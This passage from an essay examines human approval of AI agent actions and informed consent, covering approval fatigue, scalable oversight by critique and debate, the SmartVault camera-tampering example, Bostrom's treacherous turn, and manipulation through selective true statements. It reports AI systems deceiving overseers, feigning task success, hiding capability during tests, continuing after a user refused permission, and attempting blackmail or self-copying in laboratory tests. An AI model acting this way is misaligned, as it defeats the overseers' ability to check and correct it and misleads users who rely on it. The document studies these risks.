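The rules failed mainly because participants approved most of the overreach when the agent asked. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they set. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a person's approval.

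Some approval requests contain too little information for anyone to review them properly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had turned off the requests rather than answer hundreds of them. In 31, the request gave too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. O'Neill's point about consent under a description applies here. If the script deletes the user's photographs, it would be odd to say that she agreed to lose them when she agreed to "run the setup script".

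Warning people about the danger may not make them more careful. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who had heard of incidents involving agents had 2.76 times the odds of approving actions without close review, after adjusting for how much they used agents. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.32 to 5.78, and the developers were describing their own behaviour. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote for them, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review.

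*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A company should therefore not treat a thousand approvals as proof that a user is content with what its agent does. In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, a click made to clear the screen is compliance, since it satisfies the software's rule whether or not the user has authorised anything.

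The evidence on professional code review is less clear. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents proposed to public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews. The reviewers approved 27.9 percent of changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the latest tenth, while their comments on each change fell by 22 percent. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects over roughly the same months. Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approval of the agents' changes better than deserved trust does, because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. That is weak evidence, since better code also leaves a reviewer with less to comment on, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved. Even in the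 latest tenth of their reviews, the reviewers withheld approval more than half the time, so they were not approving changes automatically.

An attentive reviewer can still make decisions worse. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies of people working with AI systems. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A reviewer therefore tends to worsen the decisions of a system that outperforms her, though this doesn't mean that people decide worse with AI than without it. There may be other reasons to keep her, such as that she might stop a rare disaster or that someone must answer to the patient. But she is least able to improve the system's decisions when people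 most need a check they can't perform themselves.

### What a reviewer can change

A reviewer also needs the power to act on what she notices. Chiodo and colleagues classify human-in-the-loop arrangements by how much the human's input can change the result. They borrow the *oracle machine* from the theory of computation. This is an idealised computer that can pause, query an outside source called the oracle, and continue with the answer. The theory does not specify how the oracle finds its answers. In their model, the AI system and the procedures around it are the machine, and the reviewer is the oracle.

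A question to the reviewer counts as a *real query* only if different answers could lead to different final outputs. The power to stop the machine doesn't count. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three types of arrangement by the number of real queries, and illustrate them with a program that plans car journeys:

| Type | Real queries | Equivalent in computation theory | Route planner |
|---|---|---|---|
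| Trivial monitoring | None; the person can only stop the process | Total function | The driver takes the suggested route or ignores it |
| Endpoint action | One, and the answer is the final output | Many-one reduction | The driver picks from several routes |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no limit fixed in advance | Turing reduction | The program asks about the trip as it plans, and may suggest the train |

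Let *w* be the material the system prepares and *f* the reviewer's judgement, treated as a function. The outcome of an endpoint action is *f*(*w*). In an involved interaction, the reviewer's answer *f*(*w*₁) helps determine the next question, *w*₂, and so on, so she has more chances to correct the system before it reaches a result.

Real people are poor oracles. Chiodo and colleagues note that asking someone twenty yes-or-no questions, fixed in advance, is computationally much like showing her one list of every possible combination of answers. But that list would have 1,048,576 entries, too many for anyone to use. The classification therefore has to be read together with facts about the reviewers, such as their training, their fatigue and whether they have the courage to stop a process that everyone else wants to continue.

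The classification helps distinguish a person's apparent role in a decision from their actual one. If a loan officer makes the final decision by looking only at an applicant's credit score, a machine could replace her. Chiodo and colleagues would call this arrangement trivial monitoring, even though she seems to be performing an endpoint action. They interpret a 2023 ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union in the same way. The court held that a lender's heavy reliance on a score from the credit agency SCHUFA amounted to a solely automated decision, which European data protection law generally prohibits if it has legal or similar effects on someone.

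Calling the power to say no "trivial" is misleading. For a patient who can only accept or refuse an operation, that power is one of her most important protections. Chiodo and colleagues grant that a person who can only stop a process may still play a crucial part in safety. But a refusal protects people only if it is obeyed. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permission requests. The agent then continued with a different approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still staying within the boundary they had tried to set.

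Chiodo and colleagues also claim an unavoidable trade-off between legal responsibility and explainability. Suppose a system has a loan officer answer a dozen questions about an applicant, and each answer affects the next question. She sees more of how the decision is made and can catch mistakes early. But if the bank wrongly refuses the loan, it may be very hard to tell whether she or the software caused the error. If she had only approved the result at the end, everyone would know whom to blame, though they might well blame the wrong person. In the Uber case, the employee faced all the criminal liability, although investigators had found serious faults in the technology and in the company's approach to safety.

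Calling this tension "unavoidable" overstates it. Much of the difficulty lies in explaining afterwards what part the reviewer played in the decision, and a better explanation would make it easier to assign responsibility. The bank could log every question and answer. Chiodo and colleagues doubt that logs would be enough, and they are right that nobody can rerun the loan officer's side of the exchange to see what she would have said next. But courts do not always need to trace the cause. Chiodo and colleagues describe British cases in which workers developed a fatal cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. No one could say whose fibres had caused the disease, so the court divided liability among the employers by each one's share of the exposure. A court could similarly divide responsibility between a bank and its software supplier.

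### Checking AI with more AI

Shah and colleagues accept that people will need help from AI to review systems more capable than they are. They imagine an AI system that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check. A second AI system could search a contract for flaws and point to a few suspicious lines, and a lawyer could then quickly judge whether those lines were wrong.

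This method, called *critique*, has had some success. According to Shah and colleagues, Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that AI-written critiques helped people notice problems in text such as summaries. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues found that people caught more bugs in code when they had a model's critiques.

The critic may also be wrong, so a further proposal is *debate*. Two copies of an AI system argue before a human judge, each trying to expose flaws in the other's argument. If one tells a subtle lie, the other can win by pointing it out. A mathematical result supports the idea. With two perfect debaters, a judge who can do only a modest amount of computation could correctly decide any problem in a class called PSPACE, which computer scientists believe contains problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone. The judge needs to follow only one of an enormous number of possible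 lines of argument, because good debaters will steer towards the point where the dishonest case fails.

Debate works only if lies are harder to defend than to refute, which may not always be true. A dishonest debater could split a claim into a great many smaller claims, one of which is false, without either debater knowing which one. The honest debater then cannot show the judge where the mistake is. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem and have not solved it in general.

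The experiments that Shah and colleagues review, up to early 2025, had mixed results. Many used a reading test in which the debaters could see a passage but the judge could not. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate helped on this test when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4, then a leading language model, did. Arnesen and colleagues later trained models to debate and improved the judge's accuracy by about 4 percent. When Kenton and colleagues gave the judge, a weaker AI model, the same information as the debaters, debate did not significantly beat asking the judge directly. Judges with no coding experience gained little from watching models argue about code.

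These experiments only imitate the review of a system more capable than its reviewer. Hiding a passage from a judge deprives her of information, but it doesn't make the debaters better than she is at reasoning or persuasion, and a very capable system might be better at both. Shah and colleagues also warn that a reviewer who gets a persuasive explanation may simply defer to it, which would defeat the purpose of the review.

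Even so, relying on one machine to check another is not always circular. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of a speedometer, which measures a driver's speed more accurately than her senses can. She can trust it because she could check it by timing herself between two milestones. A reviewer can similarly test an AI critic by giving it contracts in which someone has planted errors, and Anthropic tested both its paid testers and its automated check in much this way. The results are an independent check on the critic because whoever planted the errors already knows the answers. The results would not be independent if the critic could shape all of the reviewer's evidence, including the test results.

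Planted errors, however, only test for mistakes that someone has thought to plant. The lawyer can check any flaw a critic points to by reading the lines herself, but when the critic finds nothing, she has to trust that it didn't miss one. A contract might be dangerous because of something it leaves out, or because a clause on page 12 combines badly with one on page 2,900. If the critic is a copy of the system that wrote the contract, it may well miss the same flaws.

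Anthropic's auto mode already replaces most approvals in Claude Code with an automated check. After the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked that check with synthetic examples, Anthropic strengthened it and cut its miss rate from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That seems sensible because it saves reviewers' attention for a few decisions that deserve it, but it also means that no person reviews most of what the agent does.

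### Honest claims about review

Incomplete review can still be valuable. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which does not require a person to check everything. They also divide oversight among several people. A radiologist might correct one patient's report while a developer watches for a gradual decline in performance over thousands of scans. The developer could also notice that a model does worse for one group of patients, which no one could learn from a single scan. The daily sample of 100 actions is much better suited to finding such patterns than to catching a single disaster.

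Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Wilson and colleagues use the term *humanwashing*, by analogy with greenwashing, for when a company publicly mentions a "human in the loop" to make its system sound safe without showing that the human has any effect. They quote Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, who objects that official policies assume "that people are able to effectively oversee algorithmic decision-making". He thinks such policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid blame for the harm. Companies also have a legal motive to claim human involvement, since some European data protection rights apply only to decisions based *solely* on automated processing.

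Wilson and colleagues would like people to drop the word "loop" for most of these systems. In a robot's control loop, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine. Nothing comparable happens when a bank refuses a loan. More importantly, they want people to ask, whenever they hear the word, what effect the human has and whether anyone has measured it.

Humanwashing can also damage consent. Suppose a hospital tells the woman with the shadow on her scan that a doctor checks every result, and she agrees to the biopsy partly for that reason. If the doctor spends ten seconds on each result and almost never disagrees with the model, the hospital has misled her about something that mattered to her decision, even if the model is excellent. It would do better to tell her how accurate the model is and what the doctor actually does.

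Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard the output or stop the system. The article does not require them to understand or check every output.

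Chiodo and colleagues think that reviewers might have to be superhuman to meet these expectations. A loan officer who sees only a probability of default cannot tell whether the system has discriminated against the applicant. But the article calls for risks to be prevented *or minimised*, and regulators could reasonably take "effective" oversight to mean what Gaube and colleagues mean by it. On that reading, a bank could not satisfy the law just by having someone review the score. It would need to give the reviewer other information and the authority to disagree, and someone would need to check for discrimination across many applicants.

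These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new start date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and access to essential services, including credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that books flights probably falls into neither group, so for now the company decides what approval screen its user gets.

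## The Cartesian demon worry

Testing an AI critic with planted errors works only if some of the reviewer's evidence comes from outside the system. A user whose agent books her flight, shows her the receipt and sorts her email may have little evidence about the flight that the agent did not supply. In the extreme case, a system that supplied all of her evidence could get her approval whatever the truth was.

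In his *Meditations* of 1641, René Descartes imagines the extreme case, a demon of the utmost power and cunning who devotes all his energy to deceiving him. The demon creates the illusion of the sky, the earth, colours and sounds, and even of Descartes' own hands and eyes. Descartes did not believe in this demon, but used it to find out which of his beliefs he could not doubt. He concluded that he must at least exist, since the demon could not deceive someone who did not exist.

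Descartes saw that he could defend himself against a deceiving demon by believing nothing. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (2021) imagines a demon running the experiments researchers use to compare machine-learning methods, and quotes Descartes' resolve to "withhold my assent to what is false". A researcher can hold back a conclusion with little harm. A woman with a shadow on her scan can also refuse to believe either that she has a tumour or that she doesn't, but she must still have the biopsy or go without it, and going without it could kill her.

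Descartes answered the demon worry by arguing that God exists and would not deceive him. Critics objected that this was circular, because he relied on his clearest perceptions to prove that God exists and then relied on God to guarantee those perceptions. A user who asks her agent whether its messages are accurate, and believes the answer because the agent gave it, makes a similar mistake on a smaller scale.

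### From the demon to consent

Devisch (2026), in *Evil genius*, writes that generative AI has all the characteristics of Descartes' demon, since it fabricates things without shame and never doubts itself. The comparison is loose. The demon deceives perfectly and on purpose, whereas a library catalogue can expose a chatbot that has made up a book. A worry about consent needs only the demon's control of the evidence. It can be put like this:

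1. To know that a system's account is true, a person must be able to know that the system is not deceiving her undetectably.
2. She cannot know that, because her evidence would be the same either way.
3. So she does not know that the account is true.
4. Informed consent requires her to know that it is true.
5. So her consent is not informed.

The first three steps are a standard argument for scepticism about the external world, with an AI system in place of the demon. Philosophers disagree about where the argument goes wrong, and some of their answers are more useful than others to a person facing an approval screen.

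### Knowing without ruling out the demon

The argument starts from a principle called *epistemic closure*. In its simplest version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure*, if P implies Q, anyone who knows P also knows Q. Suppose the woman knows that her flight is refundable. If it is refundable, her agent is not deceiving her into thinking so, and closure implies that she also knows she is not being deceived in this way.

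The philosopher Fred Dretske denied closure with an example set in a zoo. A father sees striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras" and tells his son they are zebras. Most people would say he knows this. If they are zebras, they are not cleverly painted mules, but he has done nothing to rule out painted mules, which would look the same to him. Dretske concluded that the father can know they are zebras without knowing that they are not painted mules.

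*Is Knowledge Safe?* (Baumann, 2008) describes Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, under which a person knows p if and only if p is true, she believes p, she would not believe p if p were false, and she would believe p if p were true. The "would" in these conditions covers only possibilities close to the actual situation. Suppose the woman's agent is honest. If the flight were not refundable, the agent would have shown her that, and she would not believe it was refundable. But if the agent were deceiving her undetectably, she would still believe that it wasn't. So she knows that the flight is refundable, but she doesn't know that the agent isn't deceiving her undetectably.

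In *Epistemic Closure and Epistemological Optimism* (2020), de Almeida observed that denying closure was still a minority view half a century after Dretske, mainly because critics had found flaws in the theories behind it. He offers counterexamples that he thinks the familiar defences of closure cannot handle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theorists find closure so obvious that they would reject Nozick's theory before they would reject closure.

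Whether or not closure holds, Nozick's theory gives the user good reason to ask whether the agent would have told her if the flight had not been refundable. If its developers trained it mainly to get approvals, perhaps it wouldn't have. In that case, she doesn't know even that the flight is refundable. Denying closure saves her knowledge only if the agent is honest, which is what she was worried about.

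Other philosophers keep closure and argue that she can know she isn't being deceived. Ernest Sosa and Steven Luper reversed Nozick's third condition, calling a belief *safe* if she could not easily have held it when it was false. Her belief that she isn't being deceived fails Nozick's test because she would still hold it in the nearest situation in which a system deceives her undetectably, however remote that situation is. The safety test ignores remote situations. If no such deception could easily have happened, her belief is safe, and she can know that she isn't being deceived. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* counts this as a strong point in favour of the theory.

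Closure can also seem to make this knowledge too easy to get. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* describes how sceptics use closure to argue that since people can't know there is no demon, they can't know they have hands, while their opponents use it to argue that since people know they have hands, they can know there is no demon. The opponents' argument has some appeal for hands, but it would be a bad way to check an agent. A woman who reasoned that her flight is refundable, and that her agent must therefore have told her the truth about it, would have learned nothing about the agent.

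Safety also depends on things the user can't see. Two users could have identical approval screens, one from a well-tested agent that would not easily have misreported the fare, and the other from an agent that misreports half of all fares but happened to get this one right. Only the user with the well-tested agent knows what she is paying for, and neither can tell from her screen which agent she has. The people who built and tested the agents are best placed to find out.

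### Possibilities a person may ignore

Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, starts from the observation that it sounds wrong to say someone knows a thing but hasn't ruled out every way of being mistaken about it. His solution is to limit what "every" covers, as we do in ordinary speech. A man in a pub who says that every glass is empty and orders another round is ignoring nearly all the glasses in the world. Similarly, on Lewis's definition, a person knows P if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which P is false, "except for those possibilities that we are properly ignoring".

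Lewis holds that evidence eliminates a possibility only if the person's experience and memory would have been different in it. Nobody can eliminate the demon by that test, but Lewis gives rules for when people may ignore a possibility they can't eliminate. People may normally assume that perception, memory and testimony are working, so a patient may usually ignore the possibility that her doctor is lying. But nobody may ignore a possibility that is actually the case or that they have enough reason to suspect, and less reason is enough when a mistake would be disastrous. Jurors in a murder trial may ignore the possibility that a marvellously trained dog fired the gun, unless the victim's mortal enemy was the world's greatest dog-trainer.

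Another of Lewis's rules says that if a person may not ignore one possibility, she may not ignore others that closely resemble it. Suppose a traveller in a region full of fake barns looks at one of the few real ones. Lewis says she doesn't know that it is a barn, because the possibility that she is looking at a fake is too much like her actual situation to ignore. A user whose agent sends her a true message may likewise not know that it is true if the same model often sends other users false ones. Lewis has to add that two situations don't count as resembling each other merely because they look the same to the person in them, or the demon could never be ignored. He admits that this exception seems ad hoc.

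Lewis's final rule causes trouble for consent. Anyone who is thinking about a possibility is not ignoring it, so it becomes relevant, however far-fetched it is. For Lewis, the sceptic is therefore right that nobody knows much, but only while people are thinking about her argument.

If informed consent required knowledge in this sense, a hospital could invalidate a patient's consent by printing on the form that its diagnostic model might be deceiving everyone undetectably. The patient wouldn't even need to be told, because in Lewis's theory, whether people can truly say she knows something depends on which possibilities they are ignoring, not on which ones she is. If two ethicists in another city started discussing demons, they could no longer truly say that she knew anything about her operation, but surely her consent doesn't depend on their conversation.

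Lewis himself says that what matters most to jurors is how strongly they should believe that the accused is guilty and how they should vote, rather than whether they can truly be said to know. A patient has even less need to settle whether they can be said to know.

### Consent without proof

A Cartesian demon could fake a surgeon as easily as a chatbot. If valid consent required a person to rule out every undetectable deception, nobody would ever have validly consented to surgery, so the problem is not specific to AI. This requirement is too strong, as is the requirement of complete information.

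A more plausible view is that consent requires the absence of deception, not proof of its absence. Suppose a doctor correctly tells a patient that an operation carries a 1 percent risk of infection, and she understands this and agrees. She can't prove that he was honest, but he was, and her consent seems to lack nothing. If he had lied about a serious risk, her consent would have been defective even if she had checked his record and found nothing wrong. Lewis treats knowledge similarly, since he judges whether a person succeeded in knowing, not how well she tried.

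This reply seems right about whether consent is valid, but it implies that a person who can't tell whether the system deceived her also can't tell whether she validly consented. Neither can anyone whose only evidence is her click. The burden of showing that she wasn't deceived then falls on the hospital or company that wants to rely on her consent, which at least has test results and logs she has never seen. It can't cite her lack of evidence of deception as a defense, because a good deception would have left her without any.

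A harder case is an agent that describes every fare as refundable, when the user's fare happens to be refundable. She gets what she thought she was paying for, and her consent to the payment seems valid, although she would have good reason to be angry with the company if she found out. But an approval screen is also meant to stop bad bookings, and this screen can't stop a non-refundable booking because she would have approved that too.

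### Total deception and a single bad source

If the deceiver controls everything, the woman's evidence is by definition the same whether or not she is being deceived, but it would usually differ if a single system were deceiving her. She can telephone the airline or look at her bank account on another device, and a deceptive agent would have to fake those too.

The possibility of total deception gives her no particular reason to distrust AI, because it counts equally against everything she could do. If a demon controlled all her evidence, the phone call would be no more reliable than the agent's message, and a human doctor's opinion would be no more reliable than a model's.

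Some philosophers, following Kant, deny that a victim of total illusion would be deceived. On one such view, which draws on John McDowell's work, a mind can have beliefs about the world only if it can sometimes perceive the world and act in it successfully. A creature that the demon had just created and fed only illusions would have no beliefs, and therefore no false ones. This theory is disputed, and it wouldn't show that the victim could consent, since a creature without beliefs can't consent. It also doesn't apply to a woman who has lived in the ordinary world for forty years and has a false belief about an airline ticket.

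In *Illusory world skepticism* (2024), the philosopher Susan Schneider describes a case of total deception in which the demon is an AI. Pandora, a superintelligent AI, builds a simulated world and gives its inhabitants fictional laws of nature, a fake history and a population of deceptive AIs. Schneider is answering David Chalmers, who argues that the things in a simulation are real, though digital, so simulated people are right to believe that their spoons exist. She accepts that the spoons are real but replies that a real world can still be an illusion if its architect has arranged it to mislead the people in it.

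Schneider calls this possibility a "serious epistemic threat", meaning that it is likely, or at least hard to dismiss as far-fetched. She allows that its probability may not reach ten percent. Her case takes for granted an argument that people are probably already living in a simulation. It adds that the most technologically advanced civilisations would probably be AIs, and that AIs are hard to align with anyone's wishes. This argument has many steps, and the odd behaviour of today's chatbots is weak evidence about the motives of a simulation's alien creator. But her answer to Chalmers also applies on a smaller scale. A bank balance is a real digital object, but an agent can still show its user the wrong balance.

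Most practical cases fall between the demon and a single bad source. If an agent also filters the woman's email and runs her browser, then looking up the fare on the airline's website may amount to asking the agent again. *AI Deception* (2023) considers a future in which AI systems in effect decide how most resources are used, and warns that the people nominally in control of them could be systematically deceived and become "mere figureheads". This could happen without a demon if people had handed over their other sources of evidence one at a time because each was inconvenient.

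### The SmartVault

A system can come to mislead people even if no one designed it to. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. Its owner can watch the diamond through a camera but cannot operate the building's complicated defences, so an AI operates them. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI carries out a sequence whose video they would like.

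Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond but leave a fake on the pedestal, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. People rate these sequences the same because the videos look the same. The AI is searching for actions that look good on camera, which can include tampering with the camera, so it need not have any wish to deceive the owner. An agent that searches for bookings its user will approve could go wrong in the same way.

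Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to have many independent sensors, such as extra cameras, but a sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all, and they consider it dangerous to keep needing more sensors to guard against one's own security system. They would rather ask the AI. If it predicts that the camera will show a diamond *because* a thief will tamper with the camera, its workings must represent the tampering somewhere. They therefore want to train a "reporter", an added component that uses those workings to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

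People can train the reporter only on cases where they already know the answer, and two kinds of reporter would get all of those right. The *direct translator* puts what the AI has worked out about the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. They disagree only when the video would fool a person, which is when the owner most needs the truth. If the training answers contain human mistakes, training would favour the human simulator, which would copy them.

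Suppose the hospital adds a reporter to its diagnostic model so that the doctor can ask whether the shadow is a tumour. If the reporter is a human simulator, its answer will be whatever the doctor would have concluded from the scan herself. She would find it reassuringly accurate, but it would be useless whenever she was wrong, and the patient would mistakenly believe that the diagnosis rested on two separate opinions.

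Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe a plausible case, even an unlikely one, in which it produces a dishonest reporter. This strict standard is reasonable for people choosing how to train very powerful systems, since they would like something close to a guarantee. But as a condition on consent, it would bring back the demon worry, because somebody can nearly always describe such a case. The SmartVault is more hopeful than Descartes' situation in one respect, because the truth about the diamond is inside a machine that, unlike the demon, people built and can examine.

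### Can testing settle it?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even long testing could fail to reveal whether a system is deceptive. An AI with unfriendly goals might realise that people were testing it and behave well until they could no longer stop it. It might even fail some tests on purpose to hide how capable it was. Bostrom called the eventual change of behaviour a *treacherous turn*.

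The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares this to a move in the philosophy of religion. Atheists often point to suffering that seems to serve no purpose, such as a deer's slow death in a forest fire. They infer that it probably serves none, and that a good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. *Sceptical theists* reply that human minds are too limited for that inference, since God may have reasons nobody can grasp. Bostrom similarly argues that we can't infer that an AI is safe from the fact that it seems safe, because of the gap between its intelligence and ours.

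Blocking such inferences can leave people without grounds for acting. Critics argue that a sceptical theist who finds a child tied to a tree, bleeding and in agony, seems to have no reason to untie the child, because for all she knows the suffering is necessary for some greater good. Danaher thinks the idea of a treacherous turn leads to a similar paralysis in how people deal with AI. If good behaviour is never evidence of safety, he wrote, then IBM's Watson, a program that had played on a quiz show, might already be hiding its true intelligence. He thought people could either reject the idea as absurd and go back to careful testing, or take it seriously and shut down AI research altogether.

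Danaher later withdrew the point about existing systems. In a summary for the IEET, a technology think tank, he reports Kaj Sotala's objection that people knew enough about how such programs worked to be confident that none was plotting. Danaher conceded that he had overstated the point, though he still doubted that anyone would recognise the moment when an AI first thought of deceiving people.

Sotala's objection also helps with consent, because it shows that a system's behaviour is not the only evidence about it. A treacherous turn requires a system that can detect when people are testing it and that gains something by passing. A model that takes in a scan and returns a number probably meets neither condition. If it did well on ten thousand old scans, the woman can rely on that result much as she would on the record of a blood test. A good test record should reassure users less if the system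 is a general-purpose agent that can read about its own testing.

Suspicion also doesn't help anyone decide what to do. If the woman decides that the model's finding of a tumour is worthless, she knows no more about whether she has one than she did before the model analysed the scan.

### What a check is worth

A simple example can show the value of an independent check. Suppose that an agent misreports 5 percent of the bookings it asks its user to approve. The user has an independent check, such as a service that gets the fare conditions directly from the airline. The check catches 80 percent of misreports and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of accurate reports.

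Out of 1,000 reports, 50 are misreports and 950 are accurate. The check passes 10 of the misreports and 855 of the accurate ones, so a report that passes has about a 1.2 percent chance of being a misreport, down from 5 percent. If the check raises an alarm, the chance rises to about 30 percent, which is high enough to justify a phone call even though most alarms are false.

Now suppose the agent controls the result, perhaps because the service's answer reaches her only through the agent. If the agent passes every report, she learns nothing from a pass, and the chance of a misreport stays at 5 percent. The table shows two more cases.

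| Check | Chance that a misreport passes | Chance that an accurate report passes | Chance of a misreport after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One independent check | 20% | 90% | 1.2% |
| Two checks with unrelated errors | 4% | 81% | 0.3% |
| One check that the agent controls half the time | 60% | 95% | 3.2% |
| One check that the agent always controls | 100% | 100% | 5% |

The second check helps this much only if it tends to miss different things than the first. If both services copy their data from the same faulty list, the second check adds little.

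Descartes' demon controls every check, so no result can change the probability that he exists. The flaw in the demon argument is that it gives no reason to think this probability was high to begin with. Someone who starts with a tiny suspicion of total deception will end with the same suspicion, and she can act as she would have anyway. A 5 percent chance that her AI agent misreports a fare is much larger, and she can reduce it.

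Whether 1.2 percent is low enough depends on what she could lose. If a misreport would cost her £200, her average loss from the remaining risk is about £2.30. If it would cost her £100,000, the average is about £1,160, and she would be wise to check again. These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to get because nobody can measure how often a check catches misreports without known misreports to test it on. The calculation also covers only false reports, so it would miss an agent that told her only the truth while changing what she wanted.

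### When deception is a real possibility

There is some evidence that people have come across Lewis's dog-trainer in the case of AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives two examples. CICERO, an agent Meta trained to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, used deception, and a robot arm appeared to have done its task when it hadn't. The arm exploited gaps in its overseers' view of it, as the SmartVault might, and the overview adds that gaining approval by deception may be more efficient than earning it. Schneider recounts an early test in which GPT-4 hired a worker online to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with a visual impairment.

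More recent findings are more worrying. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) summarises laboratory tests in which advanced language models behaved deceptively when their goals conflicted with those of their developers or users. Some lied strategically, and some attempted blackmail or tried to copy themselves out of their developers' control. Anyone who knows about these results can no longer ignore the possibility that a capable model will deceive them, at least when the stakes are high and the model has something to gain.

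The results don't show how often models deceive people in ordinary use. Researchers often design such tests to provoke deception, by giving a model a goal that people then obstruct. A woman booking a flight hasn't done that, so the rate of lying in a test shouldn't be taken as the rate she faces. Deception seems more likely if the company earns commission on expensive fares and has tuned the agent to sell them, because the agent's goal then conflicts with hers.

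The researchers also caught the models deceiving in these tests, so the tests are direct evidence only of deception that people can detect. Any deception that nobody detected would be missing from the reports. Laboratory evidence is hardly relevant to the demon argument, which concerns deception that nobody could ever detect, but it is relevant to whether a capable agent might mislead a user who has no other source to check it against.

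A sensible user would therefore treat her agent's honesty as an ordinary uncertain fact, like the honesty of a builder whose work she can't inspect. She would ask how similar agents have behaved and what this one gains from her approval, and for large payments she would check the facts with a source the agent can't influence. A company makes such checks harder if it lets one model choose the flight, write the approval message and report on whether the booking matched the message. The agent may be honest, but its own report that the booking matched should not make users more confident that it is.

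## Informing a person and manipulating a person

An independent check can show a user that what her agent told her is true, but not why it mentioned those facts and left out others. Suppose the woman planning a trip asks for a quiet hotel by the sea, and the company that runs her agent earns a commission from a hotel with a noisy bar. The agent describes the view, the breakfast and the short walk to the beach. It uses her calendar to point out that she has spent most of her recent evenings alone, and adds that guests her age rated the bar highly. All of this is true. By the end of the conversation she wants a hotel with a bar, and she approves the booking without any false beliefs about it.

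An agent can influence a user's decision this way without anyone planning it. Suppose it drafts ten truthful messages about a booking, predicts how likely she is to approve after reading each one, and sends the one with the highest chance. If the chances are spread evenly between 40 and 80 percent, a draft picked at random would get her approval 60 percent of the time, and the best of ten would get it about 76 percent of the time. The writer of a cancer screening invitation has to choose one wording for everyone, but an agent can choose a new one for each user and each payment.

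### True statements that mislead

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with her. Deception leads her to a false belief, and on the traditional account the deceiver must intend this. Manipulation influences her beliefs or wishes in a way that undermines her choice, and people disagree about which influences count as manipulation.

Deception doesn't require a false statement. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) gives the example of a politician who says that some people may have to pay higher taxes under his plan, knowing that everyone will. A news channel can also lead viewers to overestimate how much crime a group commits by constantly reporting real crimes by its members.

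Small changes to an agent's behaviour help to show where informing ends and manipulation begins. If the agent tells a traveller that one seat is left at this price, it has informed her if the claim is true, even if the news makes her hurry, and deceived her if it is false. Omissions can also matter. Suppose two agents recommend the same hotel and both have a record of a building site next door, but only one mentions it. The other has said nothing false, but a traveller who asked for quiet has good reason to complain, because the site is relevant to her request in a way that, for example, the architect's name is not.

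A third pair is harder to judge. One agent sells her travel insurance by telling her what share of travellers make a claim, and the other by telling her about a real tourist who went bankrupt after breaking a leg. The story appeals to her fear, which looks like manipulation. But if she has never thought about hospital bills, some fear is appropriate, and the percentage alone might have left her too calm.

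Tarsney avoids judging such cases by what the agent intended, because it is controversial whether AI systems have intentions and because the person affected faces the same danger either way. The example of the agent that sends the best of ten drafts supports his approach, since neither the agent nor anyone at the company need intend to change what she wants. He also rejects a definition by Carroll and colleagues under which manipulation must be covert, because advertisements often work on people who know they are meant to influence them.

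### Comparing a person with another version of herself

Most attempts to distinguish informing from manipulating compare the person with how she would have been in other circumstances. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, discusses a stopgap that Max Harms proposed in 2024 for AI systems that accept human correction. It penalises the AI for any difference between a person's values and what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms admitted that this penalises good advice as harshly as manipulation, and would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy.

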